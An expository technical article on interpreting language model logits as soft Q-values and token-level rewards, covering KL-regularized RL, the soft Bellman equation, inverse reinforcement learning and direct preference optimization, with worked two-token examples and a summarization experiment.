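# Reading language model logits as soft Q-values and token-level rewards

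## What are logits, rewards and Q-values?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score, called a logit, to every possible next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect after taking it. When an agent maximizes reward but also stays somewhat random, or stays close to an earlier version of itself, the formula that converts its Q-values into action probabilities is the same one that converts a language model's logits into probabilities for the next piece of text. Some researchers conclude from this match that a trained language model contains a reward function, and that one can recover this function from the model's outputs. If they are right, an outsider could examine what a model's training rewarded without seeing the original reward.

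### From logits to text

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network outputs one logit for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, so a further step, the softmax function, converts the list into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

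$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{\ell(s,b)/T}}$$

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is a candidate token, $\ell(s,a)$ is its logit, and *b* runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a number the user can set.

Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary is completing "The color of the sky is" and gives "blue" a logit of 5, "grey" 3 and "green" 1 (the numbers are invented). At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens them to 67%, 24% and 9%, and lowering it to 0.5 gives "blue" 98%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 100%.

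Adding the same number to all three logits, to get 105, 103 and 101 for example, doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the fraction. The probabilities therefore determine the gaps between logits only relative to the temperature, and they don't determine the logits' overall level. Anyone who interprets a logit as an amount of something, such as reward, has to account for both the temperature and the undetermined level.

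To produce text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it samples a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

### Text generation as a sequence of choices

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each step. In the token-level decision process for text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the model's next-token probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the first state is the prompt "The color of the sky". The action "is" leads to the state "The color of the sky is", and the action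 "blue" leads to the finished sentence.

The transitions are unusually simple. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, known in advance, whereas a robot cannot be sure where a push will leave a box. Once the end-of-text token appears, the state no longer changes and there is no further reward.

The reward is the hard part to define. The rules of chess define winning, but nothing in the process of generating text makes one sentence worth more than another. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe generation as a decision process that lacks a reward function, which developers have to supply from data.

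The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Many applications multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1. For text, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, this would mean a preference for shorter answers, while a factor of exactly 1 makes a correct answer of 300,000 tokens as good as one of 300. Training on human preferences normally uses 1, so the return is a plain sum.

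### Q-values, values and advantages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose the room warms by 2°F per step when the heater is on and cools by 2°F per step when it is off. The room is at 66°F and three decisions remain. The policy is to toss a coin for the first decision and then switch the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

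If the coin comes up "on", the room goes to 68, 70 and 68 degrees, for a total of 3 points. If it comes up "off", the room goes to 64, 66 and 68 degrees, for a total of 1. These totals are the actions' Q-values. An action's Q-value is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy from then on. The value of the state, written *V*, is the average of the Q-values weighted by each action's probability under the policy, which is 2 here. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus *V*, so "on" has an advantage of +1 and "off" has an advantage of −1.

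The immediate rewards are also different, at 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Switching the heater off loses one point immediately and another later, because the room needs time to warm up again. Only the Q-value includes the later loss.

For text, where transitions are certain and nobody discounts, Lambert gives the relation between the two as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

where *s′* is the text with the new token added. Consider a model that earns 1 point for a correct final answer to an algebra problem and nothing before that. A dropped minus sign in the second line costs no reward when it happens, but the Q-value of that token is low, since a correct answer has become unlikely. It follows that even if a logit is a kind of Q-value, it is not yet the reward for its token. Getting from one to the other takes the value of the next state as well.

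### Why training keeps the model random, or close to where it began

An agent that only maximizes expected return doesn't need randomness, because once it has correct Q-values, it can take the best action every time. Designers often prevent this by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions and zero when it always picks the same one, so the bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that low entropy means a model's output is predictable, but not necessarily correct.

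Language models usually get a related term, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from which this stage of training starts. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows large when the new model puts much probability on tokens that the reference model considers unlikely. The KL-regularized objective subtracts it from the reward with a weight β:

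$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Splitting the logarithm in the penalty shows how similar it is to the entropy bonus. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the penalty as two terms added to the reward: β times the log-probability of the token under the reference model, and β times the entropy of the policy. If the reference model gave every token the same probability, the first term would be constant and only the entropy bonus would matter.

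The penalty is useful in practice because the reward for a language model is usually an imperfect estimate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts against a learned estimate of human judgment. They included the KL term because it works as an entropy bonus and because it keeps the model's summaries similar to those on which the estimate was reliable. They then varied β and asked people to judge the results. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, human ratings fell behind the estimated reward, and with the weakest penalties the estimate was anti-correlated with human preferences.

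The objective has an exact solution, which is easiest to see when one treats a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* as a single action. Define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z(x)* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*.

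If the reference model gives a dull answer 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives the good answer 11% of the time at β = 10, 23% at β = 1, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. The policy approaches the reference model as β grows without limit, and concentrates on the highest-reward response as β shrinks toward zero. Even then, it gives probability only to responses that are possible under the reference model, because it multiplies the reference probabilities and a probability of zero stays zero.

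*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives this solution a second interpretation, in which the reference model is a prior, the reward acts as evidence, and π\* is the updated belief. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses the same interpretation to explain where the KL penalty comes from. Under both interpretations, the reward enters through an exponential of *r*/β, just as a logit enters the softmax through an exponential of $\ell/T$. The token-by-token solution has the same form, with "soft" Q-values (which count the bonus or penalty as part of the return) in place of the reward. These solutions describe the optimum, which a real training run only approaches, and how close it gets has to be measured.

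### The usual training pipeline

The standard recipe follows InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same kind of prediction on a small set of good answers, about 10,000 in Lambert's account. Neither stage uses a reward. Sun and van der Schaar classify both as behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation, in which a system learns to repeat the recorded choices of others.

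A reward appears in the next stage. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one; InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this. Developers then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit that number to the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden strength and that people choose in proportion to strength. Writing each strength as *e* to the power of a reward gives

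$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards mean an even split, a gap of 1 means that people pick the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting consists of making the observed choices as probable as possible. As with logits, only differences count: adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would predict the same choices. Preference data thus leave the level of the reward open before any reinforcement learning has begun.

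The resulting network is an explicit reward model. In the last stage, the language model writes responses (to about 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher under the KL penalty. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Early results were good. In the summarization study, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only supervised training.

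The reward model scores a finished response, and the algorithm assigns that score to the final token. Every earlier token receives only the KL term. Rafailov and colleagues call this a contradiction in standard practice, since the reward model treats the response as one action while the algorithm learns values token by token. Scoring only the finished response also means that if a trained model contains a reward for each token, nobody specified those rewards during training.

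The score is also distinct from what people wanted. The summarization team collected edits that improved a summary while making it shorter. Human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, which suggests that the model was biased toward longer summaries. "The reward" can therefore refer to the labelers' judgment, the reward model's output, or whatever the finished model's logits imply, and these can differ.

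Current recipes differ from this outline in ways that matter for reading rewards out of logits. Direct preference optimization drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and code, developers now commonly reward answers that pass a program's check, and Lambert reports that many of these training runs switch off the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the exact solution above no longer describes the goal of training. For several 2026 models, developers also trained specialist models separately, each with its own reinforcement learning. They then trained a single model to match all the specialists, so its logits reflect many rewards at once. Kimi K3 had nine specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten.

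### Inferring a reward from behavior

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behavior, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Sun and van der Schaar contrast this with imitation, which copies the behavior without inferring its goal. They count RLHF as a case of inverse reinforcement learning because its reward model infers an objective from human choices. Lambert agrees that the two are closely related but notes that researchers usually treat them as separate fields with different methods.

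The inverse problem rarely has one answer. Someone who watches the thermostat for a week will see the heater turn on below 70°F and off above it. A reward of 1 for being within 2 degrees of the target explains this behavior, but so does a reward of 5, and so might a reward that falls steadily with distance from 70. A reward of zero for everything also explains it, since every policy is then optimal. Data alone cannot determine which reward is correct, so the inferred reward depends on the assumptions used.

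An observer with a language model's logits can calculate the exact probability of every action the model might have taken, whereas an observer of a thermostat sees only the actions it took. Rafailov and colleagues claim that any language model's logits are the optimal soft Q-values for some reward, though they allow that this reward may not be well behaved. If training turns a reward into logits, can an observer recover that reward from them?

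## How can any language model's logits be read as soft Q-values?

If a model is exactly optimal for some reward under the KL penalty, anyone who knows β and the reference model can calculate a reward from the optimal model's logits. This calculation inverts the equations of regularized reinforcement learning. It is easier to follow after working forward from a reward to the optimal model, which can be done by hand with two tokens.

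Suppose a model's only tokens are A and B, and every response is two tokens long. Only finished responses receive a reward, which is 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB. The reference model gives each token a probability of 50% at every step, and β is 1.

### From a reward to the best policy

The KL penalty changes the ordinary relation between Q-values and rewards. Rafailov and colleagues count the reference model's share of the penalty, β times its log-probability for the token, as part of the reward for each step, which gives the soft Bellman equation:

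$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s')$$

After the last token, *V*\* is zero. Everywhere else, *V*\* is the most that any policy can achieve from that state when the entropy bonus counts too:

$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The same rearrangement that solved the whole-response problem gives the best policy and its value:

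$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

The first formula is a softmax with Q-values as the logits and β as the temperature. The second, a log-sum-exp, gives the value *V*\* that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *V*\* acts as a smoothed maximum of the Q-values. The bounds in *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) imply that it is at least the largest Q-value and at most β log *n* above it, where *n* is the vocabulary size. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes *V*\* as the policy's expected Q-value plus β times the policy's entropy.

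In the example, the calculation starts with the last token. After a first A, a second A has a Q-value of 2 + log 0.5 = 1.307, and B has 0 + log 0.5 = −0.693. The log-sum-exp of these is V(A) = 1.434. After a first B, both tokens have a Q-value of 0.307, so V(B) = 1. For the first token, A has a Q-value of 0 − 0.693 + 1.434 = 0.741 and B has 0.307. Therefore V(start) = 1.240, and the probability that the first token is A is $e^{0.741-1.240}$ = 0.607.

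The reference model would earn 1 point on average after either first token, A or B. The optimal policy does better after A because it can favor AA, which has a higher reward than AB. It chooses a second A 88% of the time, which gives an expected reward of 1.762 and a KL penalty of 0.328. Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward gives V(A) = 1.434.

The log-ratio score of the first A is log(0.607/0.5) = +0.194, although this token earns no reward. Combining the equations above explains why:

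$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

For the first A, the score is 0 + 1.434 − 1.240 = 0.194. It is positive because A raises the value of the response so far. The second A brings a reward of 2, but its score is only 0.566 because V(A) already included much of that reward. The two scores add up to 0.760, which is the reward for AA minus V(start). The scores for each other response also add up to its reward minus V(start).

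### From logits back to a reward

Solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) - V^*(s')$$

An observer can calculate every term on the right-hand side. The Q-values come from the logits, *V*\* is a log-sum-exp over the next state's logits, and the remaining term comes from the reference model. The formula gives 0.741 + 0.693 − 1.434 = 0 for the first A and 1.307 + 0.693 = 2 for the second. Both match the rewards the designers set.

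This procedure doesn't depend on where the logits came from, so Rafailov and colleagues can make their claim about any language model. Their Lemma 1 shows that each reward function has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and that each Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function.

The proof shows that the lemma's "mild assumptions" are a fixed β, a fixed reference model, and text generation that never returns to an earlier state, so all possible responses form a tree with branches that end. Two different rewards then can't have the same Q-values. If we work backward from the ends of the branches, we reach a first token where the rewards differ. The rewards agree on every later token, so the next state has the same value under both, and the Q-values at that token must differ. Every set of Q-values also comes from some reward, which we can find by subtraction.

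The lemma connects rewards to Q-values. An observer who sees only probabilities doesn't know the overall level of the logits, so they can't tell which of many related rewards is the original.

Transitions also have to be deterministic. When a model sends a query to a search engine or waits for a user's reply, the next state depends on more than the token it chose. *V*\*(*s′*) then becomes an average over possible replies, and the observer needs to know how likely each reply was. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) also notes that with random transitions, the log-ratio scores of an individual response no longer add up to its reward minus the starting value, because randomness in the replies changes the total. The result therefore applies better to a single uninterrupted response than to a long session with tools.

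These equations predate their use in language models. Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy in 2008 to infer rewards from recorded behavior, and Rafailov and colleagues take the optimal policy from Ziebart's 2010 work. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) credits several 2017 papers with establishing that optimizing an entropy-regularized policy is equivalent to solving for its soft Q-values. Those papers include work by Haarnoja, Nachum, Schulman and their colleagues. The step from Q-values back to rewards comes from Garg and colleagues (2021), who used it to learn from demonstrations. Their version needed a discount factor below 1, but Rafailov and colleagues could do without one because text forms a finite tree.

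### Units and two conventions

Rafailov and colleagues set the logits equal to the Q-values by treating β as the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, which is common in practice, the logit is Q/β, so multiplying it by β converts it back to units of reward. In their experiments, they sampled at temperature 1 from a model they had trained with β = 0.1, so a gap of 2 between two logits corresponds to a gap of only 0.2 in Q-value. If β is unknown, the logits give rewards only as multiples of β.

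Papers also disagree about where to put the reference model. The derivation above counts its log-probability inside the reward, so the model's own logits (times β) are the Q-values. Xie and colleagues keep it outside:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$$

Here *V* is β times the log of the reference model's average of $e^{Q/\beta}$. Under this convention, Q/β is the difference between the model's logit and the reference model's logit, up to a constant for each state. The values *V*, the probabilities and the log-ratio scores are the same in both, but the Q-values are not:

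| Text so far | Next token | Reward | Q, reference inside | Q, reference outside | Probability | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | 0 | 0.741 | 1.434 | 0.607 | +0.194 |
| (start) | B | 0 | 0.307 | 1.000 | 0.393 | −0.240 |
| A | A | 2 | 1.307 | 2.000 | 0.881 | +0.566 |
| A | B | 0 | −0.693 | 0.000 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
| B | A | 1 | 0.307 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| B | B | 1 | 0.307 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

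The choice between the two columns of Q-values matters when the reference model isn't uniform. With a uniform reference model, they differ by the same 0.693 everywhere. But suppose two tokens lead to equally good outcomes, and the reference model gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%. The trained model keeps these probabilities, so its logits differ by log 9, or about 2.2. If we read the raw logits as Q-values, the first token looks better by 2.2β, though it may simply be the more common word. Under the other convention, the two tokens are equal. A reward read from raw logits without a reference model, such as the endogenous reward, therefore includes this kind of prior frequency.

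Dropping a uniform reference model and keeping only the entropy bonus leaves the policy in the example unchanged, but raises V(start) from 1.240 to 2.627, or by log 2 for each of the two tokens. If responses could vary in length, longer ones would gain more, so the policy would shift toward them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the gain would be about 10.8β per token.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses "soft-advantage" for the Q-value minus the value of the *next* state, which in that paper's setting is the token's reward. The usual soft advantage subtracts the value of the current state instead. It equals the log-ratio score when the reward doesn't include the reference model.

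### The same equations from probability alone

Blondel and colleagues derive the soft Bellman equation by comparing next-token models with energy-based models, rather than by starting from an agent. An energy-based model gives a whole response a score *R* and makes its probability proportional to $e^R$. With β set to 1, the optimal policy for the KL-regularized objective is an energy-based model whose score is the reward plus the response's log-probability under the reference model.

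In the example, the reference model is uniform and cancels out. The four responses AA, AB, BA and BB have weights of $e^2$, $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^1$, or 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 2.72, for a total of 13.83. The responses that begin with A have a combined weight of 8.39, so the first token is A with probability 8.39/13.83, or 0.607, which matches the result from the soft Bellman equation. Given that first token, the second is A with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. This calculation uses only the chain rule of probability, which says that the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on.

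Any score for a whole response can be written as a sum of per-token scores *r*, because one can assign all of it to the last token. Adding the log-sum-exp of the next state's logits to each *r* gives the logits of a next-token model in which each response's probability is exactly proportional to the exponential of its total score. Subtracting the same term from the logits recovers *r*. Blondel and colleagues prove that this map is one-to-one when the scores can be arbitrary functions.

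Computing per-token scores from logits takes far less computation than computing logits from scores. It needs only one log-sum-exp per step, so a 20-token response with a vocabulary of 50,000 requires about a million logits. Computing logits from scores requires summing over every possible continuation, and there are roughly 10⁹⁴ sequences of that length. This is why developers need reinforcement learning even though they can write down its optimal solution.

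Blondel and colleagues take the result to mean that next-token models can look ahead, because the correct logit for the first A has to include the value of everything that could follow it. Other researchers have argued that next-token training is inherently short-sighted, because the model is given the correct earlier tokens and has to predict only the next one. Blondel and colleagues reply that, for a model with unlimited flexibility, this training has the same minimum as fitting an energy-based model to whole responses. They attribute any failure to plan to training that doesn't reach the minimum. They trained small Transformers on synthetic languages tiny enough for exact calculation. Both kinds of model converged to the same loss, and the map converted the energy-based model's scores into the next-token model's logits.

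For models that aren't exact, they prove a bound. If *T* is the maximum length of a response and *q*\* are the correct logits, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_q \,\|\, p_{q^*}) \le 2T \max_{s,a} |q^*(s,a) - q(s,a)|$$

where $p_q$ and $p_{q^*}$ are the two distributions over whole responses. The same bound holds with the distributions swapped. For a two-token response and a largest error of 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.4. For a thousand tokens, even a largest error of 0.01 permits a divergence of 20, which would mean that the two models' probabilities for a typical response differ by a factor of hundreds of millions. Actual errors may partly cancel, so this is a worst case, but it does mean that small errors in the logits offer little assurance about long responses. Blondel and colleagues also show that some Transformer can come as close as one likes to the correct logits, if its internal width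 grows with the vocabulary. They don't show that training finds it. They acknowledge that a next-token model has the harder job, since it must represent both the immediate score and the value of all possible futures while seeing only the past.

The plain-language summary that accompanies *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning describes a perfect next-token predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The predictor need not actually plan, because correct next-token probabilities reflect later tokens however they were produced. Someone who collected many responses from the optimal policy in the example and counted their first tokens would find A about 60.7% of the time. A table of these counts would give the correct first-token probabilities without anyone having to calculate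 anything about the second token.

### Does the identity show that a model pursues a reward?

The inversion works for any logits, including random ones. For example, we can set the logits of the earlier two-token model arbitrarily to 0.5 for A and −0.2 for B at the start, 1.1 and −0.4 after A, and 0.2 and 0.9 after B. With the same β and reference model, the inversion gives total rewards of 1.68 for AA, 0.18 for AB, 0.08 for BA and 0.78 for BB. The model is exactly optimal for these rewards even though no one trained it.

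The identity therefore can't distinguish a model that pursues a goal from one that doesn't, since it holds for every possible model. The map converts six logits into six per-token rewards, so it has as many unknowns as data and always fits. It also doesn't determine the size of the rewards, since doubling β doubles all of them and leaves the model just as optimal.

The reply is that the interesting claims concern a particular reward, and those can be false. Xie and colleagues give a formula that measures how far a model is from optimal for a reward specified in advance. For any model, the log-ratio scores of a response add up to

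$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V(x) + \text{(sum of Bellman errors)}$$

where a Bellman error is the amount by which a token's Q-value differs from its specified reward plus the value of the next state. At the optimum, all of these errors are zero. For the random model and the designers' original rewards, they sum to −0.32 for AA, +0.18 for AB, −0.92 for BA and −0.22 for BB. If these totals were all equal, the model would still rank the responses correctly. They differ by as much as 1.1 points, about half the range of the rewards themselves, so the random model is not optimal for the rewards that the designers specified.

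Applying this to a real model requires information that the logits don't contain. If developers trained the model on the KL-regularized objective with a known β and reference model, and training came close to the optimum, the errors are small and the recovered reward provides information about the reward used in training. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question for each training run.

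When the training reward is unknown, reading logits as soft Q-values depends more heavily on assumptions. *LC-ERD* (2026), a paper on self-improving reasoning models, sets out to "rigorously prove" that next-token prediction produces logits equal to optimal soft Q-values. It argues that next-token training and a form of inverse reinforcement learning have the same solutions. But inverse reinforcement learning assumes near-optimal behavior, and the equivalence doesn't show that the people who wrote the training text were close to optimal for some reward.

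Preference training is a more favorable case because the developers choose β and the reference model, and human comparisons provide evidence from outside the model about which responses should score higher.

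## What token-level reward does direct preference optimization learn?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without reinforcement learning and treats the model's log-ratio scores as the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method for whole responses in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A year later, *From r to Q* derived it again for single tokens.

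### The derivation for whole responses

Under the KL-regularized objective, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

*Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model of human choices uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so *Z(x)* cancels. DPO puts the model in training, π, in place of π\* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing

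$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

*From r to Q* has misprints in two of the steps. It writes $e^{r}$ instead of $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal policy, and it subtracts *Z(x)* from the reward instead of adding β log *Z(x)*. Its loss is still correct because the term with *Z(x)* cancels.

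In the earlier two-token example, with rewards of 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA and BB, log *Z* is 1.240, and each response's log-ratio scores add up to its reward minus 1.240. Subtracting the same amount from every reward preserves the differences between responses, so the summed scores and the rewards predict the same choices. For example, AA is 1 point above BA on both scales.

Training on a pair raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrong the current scores are. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when all scores are zero. It falls to 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 0.95 when it scores 3 points lower. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

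They also prove that log-ratios can represent any set of preferences and any optimal policy that other rewards can. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, and every family of rewards related in this way includes one that is a log-ratio. As a result, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. A total of 0.5 for an answer about cooking and 0.2 for one about tax law doesn't mean that the cooking answer is better.

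### The derivation for tokens

The token-level version starts from the sum of the rewards for all the tokens in a response. Rafailov and colleagues replace each reward with its expression from the inverted soft Bellman equation:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

For an optimal policy, *Q*\* equals β log π\* plus the value of the current state. After this substitution, each state's value appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the value of the prompt, since the value after the last token is zero:

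$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

*V*\*(*s*₀) replaces β log *Z(x)*, and both equal 1.240 in the example. Like β log *Z(x)*, it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

The resulting loss is the one above, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) gives both derivations and notes that the token-level interpretation requires no change to the algorithm. DPO therefore receives no information about individual tokens, only about which response should have the higher total. Any credit it gives to a particular token has to come from comparing many responses that share some tokens and differ in others.

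### Why the scores are advantages

Suppose the designers in the example had given 1 point for the first A, then 1 point for a second A or −1 for a B. AA would still total 2 points and AB would still total 0. The optimal policy wouldn't change, and neither would its log-ratio scores of +0.194 for the first A and +0.566 for the second.

Theorem 1 in *From r to Q* generalizes this. It counts two token-level rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential-based shaping:

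$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any function of the text so far that is zero at the end of a response. In the example, Φ is 1 after the first A and 0 everywhere else. Ng and colleagues had proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues add that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, and that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/πref). DPO can therefore represent the preferences that any token-level reward would produce, provided that people compare complete responses to the same prompt.

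DPO represents the member of the class with Φ equal to *V*\*, so each token's reward is its soft advantage. If the original reward arrives only at the end of a response, DPO's reward for each earlier token is the change in value that the token causes.

An advantage is relative to the alternatives in the same state. At every step, the average of $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ over the reference model's choices is exactly 1, so the scores can't all be negative. In the example, after a first B, both possible next tokens earn 1 point and score 0. If both earned −10 instead, they would still score 0, and the first B would get a large negative score. Someone who read these scores as rewards would conclude that the last token was harmless, which is true in the sense that nothing better was available by then.

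All of this describes an exact optimum. Rafailov and colleagues say that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

### The job-offer summary

Their first experiment looked at whether a real DPO model assigns credit sensibly. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries and used the result as the reference model. They then trained the model further with DPO at β = 0.1, for one pass through TL;DR, a set of 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

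In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary between $38,000 and $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000. A correct summary gave the offer as 38k and called the job an entry-level position. The researchers changed these details to "250k" and "management position" and colored every token by its log-ratio score. The wrong tokens scored lower, and the others kept roughly the scores they had in the correct summary. One would expect this pattern from an advantage, because the first error lowers the value of the summary and later tokens are scored relative to that lower value, so the second error can get its own low score.

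The evidence consists of a few colored examples, whose errors include "250k" in a post about a 38k offer, a wrong "busted knee" and a wrong "iPhone". The researchers call the result qualitative and don't count how often the method finds an error. They also don't compare it with a simpler signal, such as how improbable each token is under the reference model, which might well flag "250k" too. Quantitative tests of token-level credit came later.

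### Searching for likely text

Some methods improve a model's output by searching through possible continuations. They usually train a separate network to estimate the value of unfinished text, and look for the continuation with the highest reward so far plus estimated value. For a continuation of *K* tokens, with the reference model's share of the penalty included, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + V^*(s_K) \;=\; V^*(s_0) + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

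The right-hand side follows from the same cancellation as before. (*From r to Q* prints *V*\*(*s*₀) with a minus sign, which doesn't affect the search.) Since the prompt fixes *V*\*(*s*₀), the best continuation is the most probable one under the optimal policy. If DPO has reached its optimum, an ordinary search for likely text therefore needs no separate value network.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step. They generated summaries for 256 held-out posts with models trained at three values of β, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. In one sample with 20 beams, the model finished its summary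 and then began copying the post.

They interpret the decline as over-optimization, in which a search exploits errors in a learned reward. A model trained with conventional reinforcement learning on the same dataset showed a similar pattern, with a gain at two beams and a decline beyond that. The results fit the theory, but the experiment has no beam search on the reference model, so some of the initial gain might come from beam search itself rather than from DPO training.

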